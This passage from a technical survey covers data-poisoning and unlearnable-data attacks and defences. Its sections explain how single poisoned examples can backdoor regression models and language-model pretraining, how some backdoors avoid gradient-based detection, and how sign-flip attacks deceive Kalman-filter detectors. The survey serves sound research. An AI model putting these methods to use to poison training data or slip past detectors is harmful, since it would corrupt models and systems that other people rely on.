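Li and colleagues report that COIN gains 19.17 to 44.63 percentage points over earlier defences on the CIFAR datasets. These figures roughly match the average over the two datasets. COIN beat adversarial training, the strongest of those defences, by 25.4 points on CIFAR-10, 13.6 on CIFAR-100 and only 0.9 on ImageNet-100. The gain on ImageNet-100 may be small because shifts of up to two pixels do little to disguise a 9-by-9 filter.

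#### Detecting the blur at the edges

COIN distorts images, so a defender would want to apply it only to blurred ones. Li and colleagues noticed that CUDA images have dark edges. A filter centred on an edge pixel reaches past the image, where there is nothing to add. In the one-dimensional model, the middle rows of the matrix sum to 1 + 2a, but the first and last rows sum to only 1 + a. With a = 0.3, an evenly lit image would be about 19 per cent darker at its ends than in the middle.

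Their detector sums the pixel values along each of the four edges in each of the three colour channels, and a linear support vector machine classifies the image from these twelve numbers. It was right about 89 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.9 per cent on ImageNet-20. But each test mixed three blur attacks with three others and included no clean images, so the results do not show how often the detector would flag a clean image. A publisher could also avoid the dark edges by extending the image with copies of its edge pixels before blurring.

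#### Other class-wise matrices

To test whether COIN works on more than one kind of blur, Li and colleagues built two new attacks. HUDA blurs images only horizontally and VUDA only vertically, each with a strength that depends on the class. Both are weaker than CUDA, leaving average accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 41 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for CUDA. COIN raised it to 73.1 per cent for HUDA and 72.4 per cent for VUDA, while no earlier defence exceeded 50 per cent on average.

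Class-wise matrices also work on three-dimensional shapes stored as lists of points, where a 3-by-3 matrix transforms the position of each point. *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds* (2024) gives each class its own rotation, scaling or shear, and reports accuracy for five networks on a dataset with ten kinds of object. Average accuracy was 64.5 per cent with shears, 45.6 per cent with rotations and 39.6 per cent with scalings. Combining a rotation with a scaling lowered the average to 19.6 per cent.

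### Sharpening and removing fine detail

Kim and Sandoval-Segura found a simpler defence that does better than COIN on CIFAR-10. It has two steps, both of which are matrix multiplications. The first sharpens each image with a random filter whose centre weight is about 2.5 and whose four neighbouring weights are about −0.375. The second removes the finest detail by keeping only roughly the lowest 30 per cent of frequencies.

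| Treatment of the CUDA images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Random sharpening | 29.0% |
| Removing high frequencies | 37.5% |
| Fixed sharpening, then removing high frequencies | 72.6% |
| Random sharpening, then removing high frequencies | 78.5% |

Neither step achieves much alone, and the Gaussian model suggests why they work together. The class filters differ by the largest factors at high frequencies, where the blur in the example multiplies one class by 0.4 and leaves the other unchanged. Discarding those frequencies removes the clearest difference between the classes. Smaller differences remain at lower frequencies, where random sharpening partly reverses the blur and makes its strength vary between images of the same class.

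The same defence raised accuracy from 17.3 to 53.3 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 2.7 to 43.1 per cent on ImageNet-100. Training on clean data would have given 74.4 and 81.8 per cent, so much of the damage remains.

### What models learn from unlearnable data

A model with low accuracy may still have learned something about the original images. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, tested this on eleven versions of CIFAR-10 made unlearnable by added perturbations. They trained a network on each version, kept everything except its last layer, and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. Training a new last layer in the same way on a network with random weights gave 36.0 per cent accuracy.

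For six of the eleven datasets, the result was at least ten points higher, and for one it reached 70.0 per cent. These networks had learned useful features, but their last layer did not use them properly. For some datasets, the useful features appeared early in training and later disappeared, so a defender would have to save the network at the right moment. The results also varied with the method, and one class-wise dataset gave only 34.1 per cent, slightly less than random weights did. So an owner who wants to keep a scraper from extracting anything useful can't rely on low test accuracy as a measure of protection.

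Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also developed a defence that is itself a matrix. They fit a linear classifier to the altered images, which gives one weight vector per class. They then compute a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the same directions as those weight vectors. Finally, they replace each image x by

(I − QQᵀ)x.

This extends the projection I − vvᵀ to several directions. On CIFAR-10 it deletes ten of 3,072 dimensions and lowers accuracy after clean training from 94.4 to 90.2 per cent.

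The projection works well when the publisher adds the same vector to every image of a class. On one such dataset, it raised accuracy from 14.5 to 90.0 per cent, more than adversarial training did. It failed against some methods that add a different perturbation to each image.

Deleting the directions found by a linear classifier does little against class-wise matrices too. When Li and colleagues tried it on CUDA, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 24.9 to 30.7 per cent. A class-wise added vector shifts the average of a class, which a linear classifier can detect. A class-wise matrix also changes how the pixels vary together, and the deletion leaves most of that change in place.

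### Attacks and defences in late 2025 and 2026

CUDA has held up well against defences designed for other attacks. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen attacks under seven defences, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. COIN raised accuracy on CUDA to 72.0 per cent, but none of the other six raised it above 49.3 per cent. COIN is also specialised, leaving accuracy below 26 per cent for several attacks that add noise, including some that adversarial training or compression largely defeats.

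The strongest attack in that comparison was DUNE, introduced in the same paper, which uses addition instead of multiplication. It shifts each colour channel by a fixed amount that depends on the class, and adds a small perturbation that differs for each image. A defence that removes one part tends to leave the other. COIN reached only 19.2 per cent accuracy against it, and the best single defence, which cleans images with a generative model, reached 57.5 per cent. Normalising the colour channels of each image removes a constant shift, and JPEG compression then weakens the remaining noise. Together they raised accuracy to 68.0 per cent.

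Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, looked for an attack that survives the removal of high frequencies. They trained a network to generate perturbations while deleting a random band of frequencies at each step, so that the perturbations could not depend on any one band. With high frequencies removed from the altered images, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 24 and 54 per cent for five earlier attacks and 10.1 per cent for FUSE. With the projection defence, accuracy under FUSE was 10.5 per cent. Strong JPEG compression combined with frequency filtering raised it to 54.6 per cent, compared with 82.2 per cent for clean images treated the same way. Cai and colleagues did not test COIN.

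Two other recent attacks sharply reduce the accuracy of models trained from scratch. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports accuracy of 12.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 9.9 per cent on the harder Tiny-ImageNet. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a weaker effect on CIFAR-10, with accuracy of 28.1 per cent, but its altered images also lower accuracy when mixed with clean ones, whereas CUDA images barely affect a model that also has clean data. A model trained on the clean half of a dataset reached 91.2 per cent, and adding the altered images lowered this to 69.7 per cent.

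#### Pretrained models

Many developers start from a model already trained on other images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Priors Backfire* that this undoes much of the protection. They trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 further on altered CIFAR-10 images. Five of six earlier attacks left its accuracy above 54 per cent, and one of these left it at 82.7 per cent, close to the 84.1 per cent for clean images. Their own attack, BAIT, links each perturbation to a wrong class while designing it, and reduced accuracy to 14.4 per cent.

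CUDA was not among the six, but Sadasivan and colleagues had tested it on a pretrained ResNet-18. Accuracy was 42.4 per cent when they retrained the whole network and 48.2 per cent when they replaced only the last layer.

Protection is much weaker against a model with broader pretraining. Cai and colleagues trained the last parts of CLIP, a model pretrained on pairs of images and captions, on altered CIFAR-10 images. FUSE reduced CLIP's accuracy from 90.5 to 86.2 per cent, and five other attacks reduced it by less than one point. CLIP had already reached 79.2 per cent before training on any CIFAR-10 images.

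#### Who is ahead

Defenders are ahead against class-wise blurs, although they have not recovered the accuracy of training on clean data. Publishers are ahead with the newest added perturbations when the model trains from scratch. The table compares results for CIFAR-10, using the most effective defence reported in the papers above.

| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Most effective defence | Accuracy with defence |
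|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA (2023) | 23.3% | Random sharpening and frequency filtering | 78.5% |
| DUNE (2026) | 13.3% | Colour normalisation and JPEG compression | 68.0% |
| FUSE (2026) | 9.4% | Frequency filtering and strong JPEG compression | 54.6% |

The CLIP results favour the scraper, while BAIT shows that a publisher can still mislead a smaller pretrained network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that publishers cannot change images after releasing them, so the images have to withstand every defence invented later. Someone who downloaded CUDA images in 2023 could get at most about 51 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the defences Sadasivan and colleagues had tried. The sharpening method from 2024 could bring that close to 80 per cent with the same images.

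## Changing the data matrix of a regression

Many poisoning attacks on regression, unlike a class-wise blur, add something to the data, such as a new row or a shift of a few existing rows. The simplest add a rank-1 table abᵀ to the data matrix X, where the vector a has one entry per example and b has one entry per feature. Example i then moves by aᵢb, so all examples move along b, each by its own amount. Adding abᵀ sometimes has the same effect as multiplying X by a matrix, and the results about matrices then also apply to the attack.

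### When an addition is also a multiplication

Suppose neither a nor b is zero. The addition is a change of features, meaning that X + abᵀ = XM for some matrix M, exactly when Xc = a has a solution c. If it has one, then

X(I + cbᵀ) = X + (Xc)bᵀ = X + abᵀ.

Conversely, if XM = X + abᵀ, then X(M − I) = abᵀ. Multiplying both sides on the right by b/‖b‖² gives Xc = a, where c = (M − I)b/‖b‖².

The addition is a mixing of examples, RX, exactly when Xᵀg = b has a solution g. In that case

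(I + agᵀ)X = X + a(Xᵀg)ᵀ = X + abᵀ.

For the converse, multiplying (R − I)X = abᵀ on the left by aᵀ/‖a‖² shows that b must lie in the row space of X, the set of all weighted sums of its rows. If the added table has a higher rank, either each of its columns must satisfy the condition on a, or each of its rows must satisfy the condition on b.

Of the three emails (3, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the third is two thirds of the sum of the first two, so Xc = a has a solution only if a₃ = ⅔(a₁ + a₂). Adding one "meeting" for every "free" corresponds to a = (3, 0, 2) and b = (0, 1). This a satisfies the condition, and the solution is c = (1, 0). The matrix I + cbᵀ = [1 1; 0 1] is the transpose of the one that made the same change in earlier examples.

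Adding one "meeting" to the first email alone means a = (1, 0, 0), which fails the test. But mixing examples can make this change, because g = (0, ½, 0) solves Xᵀg = b. Adding half of the second email to the first gives (3, 1) + ½(0, 2) = (3, 2).

Li, Lai and Cui (2020) point out in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* that several common edits have rank 1. In the table, eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the last two columns show the results of the tests above.

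| Edit | a | b | Change of features? | Mixing of examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete feature j | Minus column j | eⱼ | Always | If eⱼ is in the row space |
| Set example i to zero | −eᵢ | xᵢ | If xᵢ is not a weighted sum of the other examples | Always |
| Raise one entry by δ | δeᵢ | eⱼ | If xᵢ is not a weighted sum of the other examples | If eⱼ is in the row space |
| Fill an added row of zeros with x₀ | eₙ₊₁ | x₀ | Never | If x₀ is in the row space |

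### Inserted examples as combinations of rows

If X has full column rank, its row space contains every vector with d entries, so any new example is a weighted sum of existing ones. For example, the email (5, 0) is 5/3 times the first email minus 5/6 times the second. An unrestricted matrix on the example side can therefore insert any example.

Applying the same matrix to the labels does not help here. The weights 4, 1.5 and −3.5 produce the email (5, 0) with the label −1, and other weights produce any other email with any other label. Limiting the weights would help. For example, if they had to be non-negative and add up to 1, no new email could contain "free" more than three times.

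*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves that, without limits on labels or sizes, one inserted example is enough to control the whole model in linear and logistic regression. In least squares, an example (x, y) contributes the gradient (u·x − y)x at the weights u. The attacker picks the desired u, sums the clean data's gradients at u, and inserts an example whose gradient cancels the sum.

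Suppose the attacker wants the weights u = (0, 1), which give "free" no weight and make "meeting" a sign of spam. At u, the clean gradients add up to (2, 8). Inserting the email (2, 8) with the label 9 adds a gradient of −(2, 8), which cancels this sum, so retraining gives exactly the weights (0, 1).

Restricting labels to +1 and −1 blocks this attack. The new email has to be a multiple k of (2, 8) with the label 8k + 1/k, whose absolute value is at least about 5.7. In logistic regression, an ordinary label works, but the features may have to be very large, so limiting their size blocks the construction instead.

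Hoang also considers two defences, which are shortening long gradients and replacing the average gradient with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all gradients. With H honest and P poisoned examples, if the model has at least 169H²/P² parameters, the attacker can with high probability make training stop at any chosen weights despite either defence. With 100 honest examples per poisoned one, this threshold is about 1.7 million parameters. The proof assumes a large dataset whose honest feature vectors have no preferred direction. In high dimensions, each honest gradient is then nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the weights should move, while the attacker can make all the poisoned gradients point the same way.

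An attacker can gain even more by inserting an example outside the row space. Suppose no training email contains "winner", and a spammer adds a training email that consists of "winner" twice and is labeled −1. Ridge regression with λ = 2 gives "winner" a weight of −2/(2² + 2) = −1/3 and leaves the other weights unchanged. Emails without the word keep their scores, but adding "winner" four times to the first email lowers its score from 1.07 to −0.26.

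Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that predictions on clean data stay the same whenever the new example lies in a direction the clean data do not use. For other cases, their attacker draws a random direction and inserts one long example along it. The attacker must know the number of training examples, a bound on their length and the training settings, but does not need to know any individual example. In tests on standard datasets, including Spambase, the attack succeeded every time with much shorter examples than the proof requires. They did not study whether an outlier filter would catch the example.

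### The most damaging single example

An attacker may want to change one particular coefficient, perhaps to make a variable look irrelevant. Li and colleagues give the attacker a budget η for the length of the new example, with its label counted as one more coordinate. Let w be the clean least-squares weights and S = (XᵀX)⁻¹. Inserting (x₀, y₀) changes the weights to

w + Sx₀ · (y₀ − w·x₀)/(1 + x₀ᵀSx₀).

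The numerator contains the old model's error on the new example, and the denominator dampens the effect of examples that differ greatly from the rest. Finding the best example is not a convex problem, but it reduces to finding an eigenvalue and has an exact solution. With h for column i of S and N = (I + η²S)⁻¹, the largest changes to coefficient i in the two directions are

(η²/2) · (−hᵀNw ± √(hᵀNh · (1 + wᵀNw))).

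For the three emails, let η be 3.3, the length of the vector formed by the first email and its label. The attacker can move the weight of "free" from 0.56 to anywhere between −0.13 and 0.90. But the example that achieves −0.13 can't be a real email, because it has about −0.57 mentions of "meeting" and a label of −2.58. A real email with three mentions of "free" and the label −1 is within the same limit and lowers the weight to 0.07.

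Li and colleagues tested the method on a regression that predicts Istanbul Stock Exchange returns from seven international indexes, using 536 records. One optimised example raised the chosen coefficient far more than the best of 10,000 random ones. That example stood out from the data, but an attacker can replace it with K copies, each scaled by 1/√K, without changing the weights, because XᵀX and Xᵀy stay the same. With 16 copies, the poisoned points looked like ordinary data.

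The attack also changed other coefficients noticeably. A second version penalises these changes, which makes the objective a ratio of fourth-degree polynomials. Li and colleagues solve it with a sequence of convex approximations, and in their tests the second or third approximation was already exact. In one example with η = 1, the attack reduced the sixth coefficient to zero and left the rest unchanged.

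### The most damaging rank-one change

A stronger adversary may add any table abᵀ whose Frobenius norm is at most η. The damage has no upper limit once η reaches the smallest singular value of X, the smallest factor σ by which X changes the length of any vector. To see why, let v be a vector of length 1 with ‖Xv‖ = σ. Adding −t(Xv)vᵀ costs tσ and gives

X(I − tvvᵀ),

which is a change of features. It shrinks the direction v by a factor of 1 − t, and least squares compensates by multiplying its weight along v by 1/(1 − t). That factor grows without limit as t approaches 1.

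For the three emails, σ is 1.93, less than half the Frobenius norm of the whole table. The weights change from (0.56, −0.32) to (3.78, −4.60) at t = 0.9, and to about (36, −47) at t = 0.99. At t = 1 the matrix is a projection and the weights are no longer unique. A ridge penalty would keep the weights bounded.

Below this threshold, Li and colleagues search for the best attack by alternating optimization. They hold b fixed and compute the best a, then hold a fixed and compute the best b, and repeat. Each step can be solved exactly and never weakens the attack. The method converges to a point that no small change improves to first order, which may not be the best attack overall. On the stock data, where σ was only 0.053, it found stronger attacks than projected gradient descent and was more stable close to the threshold.

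They also attacked a regression that predicts the quality of red wines from eleven chemical measurements, trying to inflate the coefficient for density. The error on the altered training data stayed low, but predictions for unaltered wines became extremely poor. Applying the matrix I − tvvᵀ with t below 1 would produce the same pattern, because the change is invertible and affects only the training data.

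### Shifting and relabelling part of a class

In *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, Granziol and Flynn (2025) analyse a simple backdoor attack. The features are independent standard normal numbers that carry no information about the labels, half of which are +1 and half −1. The adversary takes examples labelled −1, amounting to a fraction θ of the whole dataset, and changes their labels to +1. It also adds a trigger αv to each, where v has length 1 and α is the trigger's strength. This changes the data matrix from X to X + αuvᵀ, where u has a 1 for each poisoned example and a 0 for the rest.

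In general, no change of features can do this. It would require a vector c with c·x = α for every poisoned example and c·x = 0 for every other one. These n equations in d unknowns have no solution when the data are random and n > d. A class-wise matrix fails for the same reason if enough of the class stays unaltered. A change of features can work if some feature already marks the examples that the adversary picks. Mixing examples works whenever X has full column rank, but the matrix then depends on the data.

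With plenty of data, the effect on least squares is easy to calculate. The average of xxᵀ changes from I to I + α²θvvᵀ, and the average of yx changes from zero to αθv. The weights are therefore αθ/(1 + α²θ) times v, and a new input with the trigger has an average score of

α²θ/(1 + α²θ).

Granziol and Flynn's formula is twice as large. It cannot be right, because the score would then approach 2 when every poisoned example has the label 1. The extra factor seems to come from using the change in the label, which is 2, instead of the new label, which is 1.

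Either way, the score grows in proportion to θ while θ is small, grows with the square of α, and then levels off. With 1 per cent of the data poisoned and 0.013 features per example, as in MNIST, the trigger produces a positive score about 53 per cent of the time for α = 1, 76 per cent for α = 3 and 95 per cent for α = 5, compared with 50 per cent without poisoning.

In a test on real images, they put a small cross in the corner of 10 per cent of the MNIST digits other than zero and relabelled them as zeros. The accuracy of a linear softmax classifier fell only from 88.24 to 87.75 per cent. Among images that both the clean and the poisoned model classified correctly, adding the cross made the poisoned model label 79.8 per cent as zeros.

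#### Stronger triggers can weaken the attack

The calculation assumes the same trigger strength in training and at test time. A real attacker may choose the training strength freely but have to keep the test trigger small, like a sticker on a road sign. The attack then depends on the weight along v, αθ/(1 + α²θ), which is largest at α = 1/√θ, or α = 10 when 1 per cent of the examples are poisoned. At higher training strengths, the model can fit the poisoned examples with a smaller weight, so a fixed test trigger has less effect.

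*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same peak occurs when the classes really differ, when features are correlated, and when the loss is logistic. For the squared loss, it also proves that the most effective trigger direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. If the variance along v is s², the weight in the simple calculation becomes αθ/(s² + α²θ), which is larger for smaller s.

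Accuracy on clean data rises with the strength of the trigger used in training. When the trigger is weak, the poisoned examples look like mislabelled members of class −1, and fitting them pulls the weights away from the real difference between the classes. The model can use a strong trigger to fit these examples instead, which leaves the class signal larger relative to the random errors in the weights. In a calculation for two CIFAR-10 classes, those errors accounted for about a fifth of the variance of the scores. Flynn and colleagues saw all three patterns in a ResNet-18 trained on the same classes with 5 per cent of the data poisoned.

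### What poisoning does to the solver

These results assume that the learner finds the exact least-squares weights. Large systems often require iterative solvers, which improve an initial guess step by step. *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Linear System Solvers from a Data Poisoning Perspective* (Liu, Carr and Sun, 2024) compared six iterative solvers on an artificial system with 20 equations and 20 unknowns. It used two attacks, one that used the test labels to maximise the error and one that maximised the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value.

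| Solver | Steps, clean data | Steps, error attack | Steps, condition attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 106 | 398 | 910 |
| Jacobi | 32 | 53 | 84 |
| Gauss–Seidel | 12 | 28 | 43 |
| Conjugate gradient | 14 | 29 | 17 |
| GMRES | 14 | 14 | 15 |

Under the largest attacks, successive over-relaxation, the sixth solver, took as many steps as Gauss–Seidel. All six solvers reached the same wrong answer, so the choice of solver affected how long training took but not how much damage the attack did. Preconditioning, which transforms the system into one that is easier to solve, restored much of the speed.

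Liu and colleagues also conclude that the condition attack does more harm than the error attack when the learner solves the equations directly. Their figures support this only at the largest of four budgets. At the other three, the error attack did about three times as much harm. The error attack's damage fell when the budget rose from 0.5 to 1, even though the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does, so the search missed the worst case at 1.

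### How damage grows with the share of poison

If the loss is smooth and has a single well-defined minimum, a small fraction ε of poisoned data moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. The loss on clean data is flat at its minimum, so it rises only in proportion to ε². In the trigger attack above, for example, the weights have length αθ for small θ, and the squared error on clean data rises by about α²θ².

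Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, found a different pattern in language models. They trained models similar to OLMo, an open language model, on text with varying shares ε of random poison and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The increase in perplexity on clean text followed a power law εᵃ, but the exponent a was usually not a whole number and changed with model size and training time.

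To explain this, they solve a regression in which each example has one non-zero feature. Its size is heavy-tailed, so a few examples are extremely large, and a larger exponent q makes these rarer. The learner caps each example's influence at τ. A higher cap keeps more of the rare, informative examples but also gives poisoned ones more influence. With the best cap for each ε, the damage grows as

- ε^(q/(q + 2)) if the number of examples per feature stays fixed as ε shrinks
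- ε^(2 − 2/q) if there are very many examples per feature.

In the first case, a single poisoned example can dominate a feature, and ε determines how many features are affected. In the second, every feature contains some poison, but clean examples dilute it. For q = 2 the exponents are ½ and 1, so halving the share of poison reduces the damage by 29 and 50 per cent respectively. In a smooth model the damage would fall by 75 per cent. Halder and colleagues confirmed both exponents in simulations of the regression.

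The step to language models is less certain and rests on what Halder and colleagues present as modelling assumptions. They treat limited training time as a cap, because training has not yet learned the directions in which the loss curves only slightly. They also assume that the inverses of these curvatures are heavy-tailed, which measurements on one 168-million-parameter model support, and that training stops near a particular point that depends on ε.

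### How far linear regression represents larger models

Li (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning Algorithms*, gives a practical reason for starting with linear regression: experiments on deep networks can show that an attack works, but usually not that it is the best possible one. The linear theory has also predicted some behaviour of larger models, such as the peak in trigger strength. Granziol and Flynn found that a backdoor's success in image networks rises steeply with the poisoned fraction and then levels off, as in their formula, but they state that their theory does not extend to deep networks.

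Linear models are a poor guide to whether a defender can detect a backdoor. If a trigger of length α raises a linear score by Δ, the weight vector w must have length at least Δ/α, since w·(αv) cannot exceed α‖w‖ for any unit vector v. The weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so a small trigger with a large effect always requires a large gradient.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, shows that this link can break in kernel ridge regression, a non-linear method that also serves as a model of very wide neural networks. With a Gaussian kernel of width ℓ, let a cluster of poisoned examples lie at distance r from the triggered input and raise its score by Δ. The cluster then adds a squared gradient of

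(r²/ℓ⁴) · Δ².

As r shrinks, this goes to zero while Δ does not, so the backdoor works but is almost undetectable in the gradient. In deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Granziol found that backdoors began to work at poisoning rates too low for a defender to detect the trigger in the curvature of the loss.

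## Sensor data, where a linear attack can be the worst attack

An adversary who may use only matrices is usually weaker than one who may change the data freely, but in remote state estimation, a problem from control engineering, both can do equal damage. Under a common stealth condition, the most damaging attack in this setting multiplies the data by −1.

### A sensor that sends its prediction errors

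Suppose a sensor measures a process, such as the temperature in a tank, and reports to a distant computer that estimates the process's state x. At each time step the state changes from x to Ax + w, and the sensor measures y = Cx + v, where w and v are random noise with covariances Q and R. A and C describe the process here, as is usual in control engineering, and T is the manipulation matrix.

A Kalman filter estimates the state by repeating two steps:

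1. Multiply the last estimate by A to predict the current state.
2. Subtract the measurement it expected from the actual one. This difference is the innovation z, and the filter adds Kz to its prediction.

The gain K is larger when the sensor is more accurate. If C = 1, K = 0.58, the prediction is 10 and the sensor reads 12, then the innovation is 2 and the new estimate is 11.16.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Innovation-Based Deception Attack on Remote State Estimation*, consider a sensor that runs its own Kalman filter and sends only the innovations z. The remote computer makes the same predictions and adds Kz to each, so it normally reaches the same estimates with less work. Innovations are also easy to check because, with Gaussian noise, they are independent with mean zero and covariance S = CPCᵀ + R, where P is the covariance of the prediction error. The detector adds up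 zᵀS⁻¹z over the most recent time steps and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. When z is a single number, each term is z²/S, so the detector checks whether the innovations vary more than they should.

### Flipping the sign

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Linear Cyber-Attack on Remote State Estimation*, study an attacker who can read and replace everything the sensor sends. The attacker replaces z by Tz + b, where b is independent Gaussian noise with average zero and covariance L. To stay hidden, the false innovation must have the same distribution as the true one, so

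TSTᵀ + L = S.

If z is a single number, T can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the noise makes up the rest of the variance. The estimation error is largest when T = −I and there is no noise. In the example above, the estimate then moves down to 8.84 instead of up to 11.16. The detector's total does not change, because (−z)² = z².

Wu and colleagues let the attacker apply any function to the current innovation, including those no matrix can express, and change the function at every time step, as long as the result keeps the original distribution. They find that T = −I already meets their criterion for maximum damage, so using the same matrix at every step does as much harm as choosing any allowed function each time.

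### Why only a covariance matters

Let the state be a single number, and let e be the remote computer's prediction error, with variance V. After the computer receives a false innovation z̃, its error is e − Kz̃, and its next prediction error is A(e − Kz̃) + w. The variance of that error is

A²(V − 2K·cov(e, z̃) + K²·var(z̃)) + Q.

Past events determine V, and the stealth condition fixes var(z̃) at S. The attacker can therefore influence only the covariance between e and z̃, and does the most damage by making it as negative as possible.

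The error e is the sum of the error of the sensor's own filter and the distortion from earlier false data. If the attacker has used only one innovation at a time, the distortion depends on past innovations, which are independent of the current one. It therefore adds nothing to the covariance. The best guess of the remaining part of e from z is Kz, so for any function f,

cov(e, f(z)) = K·cov(z, f(z)).

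Both z and f(z) have variance S, so their covariance cannot be lower than −S, and only f(z) = −z reaches that value. A non-linear attack could, for example, flip the sign of only the innovations smaller than 1 in size. The result would still have the right distribution, but its covariance with z would be higher than −S.

Wu and colleagues' proof also covers states with several components. The true innovation's covariance with the prediction error is PCᵀ, which makes the next error as small as possible. The damage depends linearly on this covariance, so the next error is largest at the opposite value, −PCᵀ, which T = −I produces.

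### A worked example

Wu and colleagues simulate a system with A = 0.8 and C = Q = R = 1. Without an attack, cov(e, z) = V, var(z) = V + 1 and K = V/(V + 1), and the recursion simplifies to

V = 0.64·V/(V + 1) + 1, or V² − 0.64V − 1 = 0.

The positive solution is V = 1.37, so K = 0.578 and S = 2.37.

If the attacker multiplies every innovation by the zero matrix, which represents deletion, the computer never corrects its predictions. The recursion becomes V = 0.64V + 1, which gives V = 1/0.36 = 2.78.

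If the attacker flips every sign, the covariance is −1.37. The term −2K·cov(e, z̃) is then 1.584, and K²S is 0.792, so

V = 0.64(V + 2.376) + 1 = 0.64V + 2.52,

and V = 2.52/0.36 = 7.00. Flipped data are thus much worse than no data. Replacing each innovation with fresh random noise of the same variance makes the covariance zero and gives V = 4.19.

In this example the error levels off because the factor 0.8 shrinks old mistakes at every step. In an unstable process, old mistakes grow, and Wu and colleagues show that the gap between the attacked and the normal error grows without limit.

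### Attacks that use past data

The proof depends on the attacker using only the current innovation. An attacker who also remembers the false data sent so far knows roughly how wrong the remote computer is and can push it further in the same direction. Zhou (2022), in *Optimal Cyber-Attacks under Energy and Stealthiness Constraints in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the stronger linear attacks this led to, including one that added a single older innovation and another that used an interval of them.

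Zhou then derives the worst attack on a detector that checks one innovation at a time, without assuming that the attack is linear. The attacker computes the best estimate of e from all available data, multiplies it by a negative number and, if necessary, adds noise. The multiplier gives the false innovation the right variance. The best estimate is a weighted sum of past and present data, so the worst attack is still linear. A single matrix applied to a long vector of all the innovations can produce the whole attack. Restricting the attacker to linear attacks again does not weaken the worst attack, but restricting it to the current innovation weakens it greatly. In the worked example, Zhou's attack raises the error variance to 17.0, compared with 7.00 for the sign flip.

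The stronger attack is easier to detect because its false innovations change slowly. In the example, consecutive values have a correlation of about 0.98, whereas true innovations are uncorrelated. In Zhou's simulations, an attack designed for a one-step detector could not evade a detector that adds up two steps.

An attacker who cannot read any of the data can still exploit a one-step detector. In the example, Zhou's solution for this case amounts to drawing one random number from the right distribution and sending that same number at every step. This raises the error variance to 15.4, more than twice what flipping signs produces.

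| What the computer receives | Error variance | Does each value have the normal distribution? | Does the whole sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True innovations | 1.37 | Yes | Yes |
| Zeros | 2.78 | No | No |
| Fresh noise with the normal variance | 4.19 | Yes | Yes |
| Flipped innovations | 7.00 | Yes | Yes |
| One random number, repeated | 15.4 | Yes | No |
| Zhou's attack using past data | 17.0 | Yes | No |

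#### When the whole sequence has to look normal

The disagreement over the worst attack therefore comes largely from differences in what the detector checks. If the whole sequence must keep its normal distribution, the sign flip is again the worst attack, even when the attacker can use past data and non-linear functions.

In the example, the distortion is U − Ũ, where U is the total effect that the true past innovations would have had on the current prediction and Ũ is the effect of the false ones. If both sequences have the same distribution, U and Ũ both have variance 1.41. The variance of their difference is at most four times that, 5.63, and flipping the sign of every innovation reaches this limit because it makes Ũ = −U. The error of the sensor's own filter is independent of all past innovations, so its variance of 1.37 is added to this, for a total of 7.00.

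Real detectors often lie between the two extremes. For a detector that sums over a fixed number of steps, Zhou's attacker removes from the estimate of e the part that correlates with the false innovations still inside the detector's window. A longer window leaves less of the estimate for the attacker to use.

#### Looser limits on detection

An attacker may also accept a small risk of detection. Researchers often limit this risk through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily a test can tell two distributions apart. In *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2020) make each false innovation a weighted sum of the previous false one and the current true one. If the sequence has to keep its exact distribution, the only options in this family are to leave the true innovation z unchanged or flip its sign, and flipping it does more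 damage. Once small deviations are allowed, using the previous false innovation increases the damage. In the worked example, with a divergence of 0.1 per step, the attacker can raise the error variance to 9.0 without past data and to 10.7 with them.

A 2021 analysis found that several published linear attacks designed for looser detection limits were suboptimal because their derivations mishandled constraints on the covariance.

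#### Extra sensors

Side information can help the attacker too. Zhou discusses an earlier paper that concluded, puzzlingly, that in unstable systems with a single state variable, an attacker gained nothing from combining the intercepted data with readings from an extra sensor. This is partly because the paper combined the data into the best estimate of the process's state, whereas the attacker needs the best estimate of the remote computer's error. With that estimate, extra information always helps, though sometimes only slightly. In the worked example, an attacker who knows the state exactly raises the error variance from 17.0 to 17.4.

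Having several sensors can also help the defender. *Worst-case Analysis of Innovation-based Linear Attack* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2016) covers sensors whose innovations are correlated because they measure the same process. If the attacker flips only one sensor's innovations, their correlations with the others change sign, which a detector that checks all sensors together can pick up. The best attack on one sensor splits its innovation into the part that can be predicted from the other sensors and the remainder, and flips only the remainder. This is still a matrix multiplication, but the attacker has to read every sensor's data and also falsify the predictions that the computer sends back to the sensors. The best target is the sensor with the most accurate data.

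### Detection when the noise is not Gaussian

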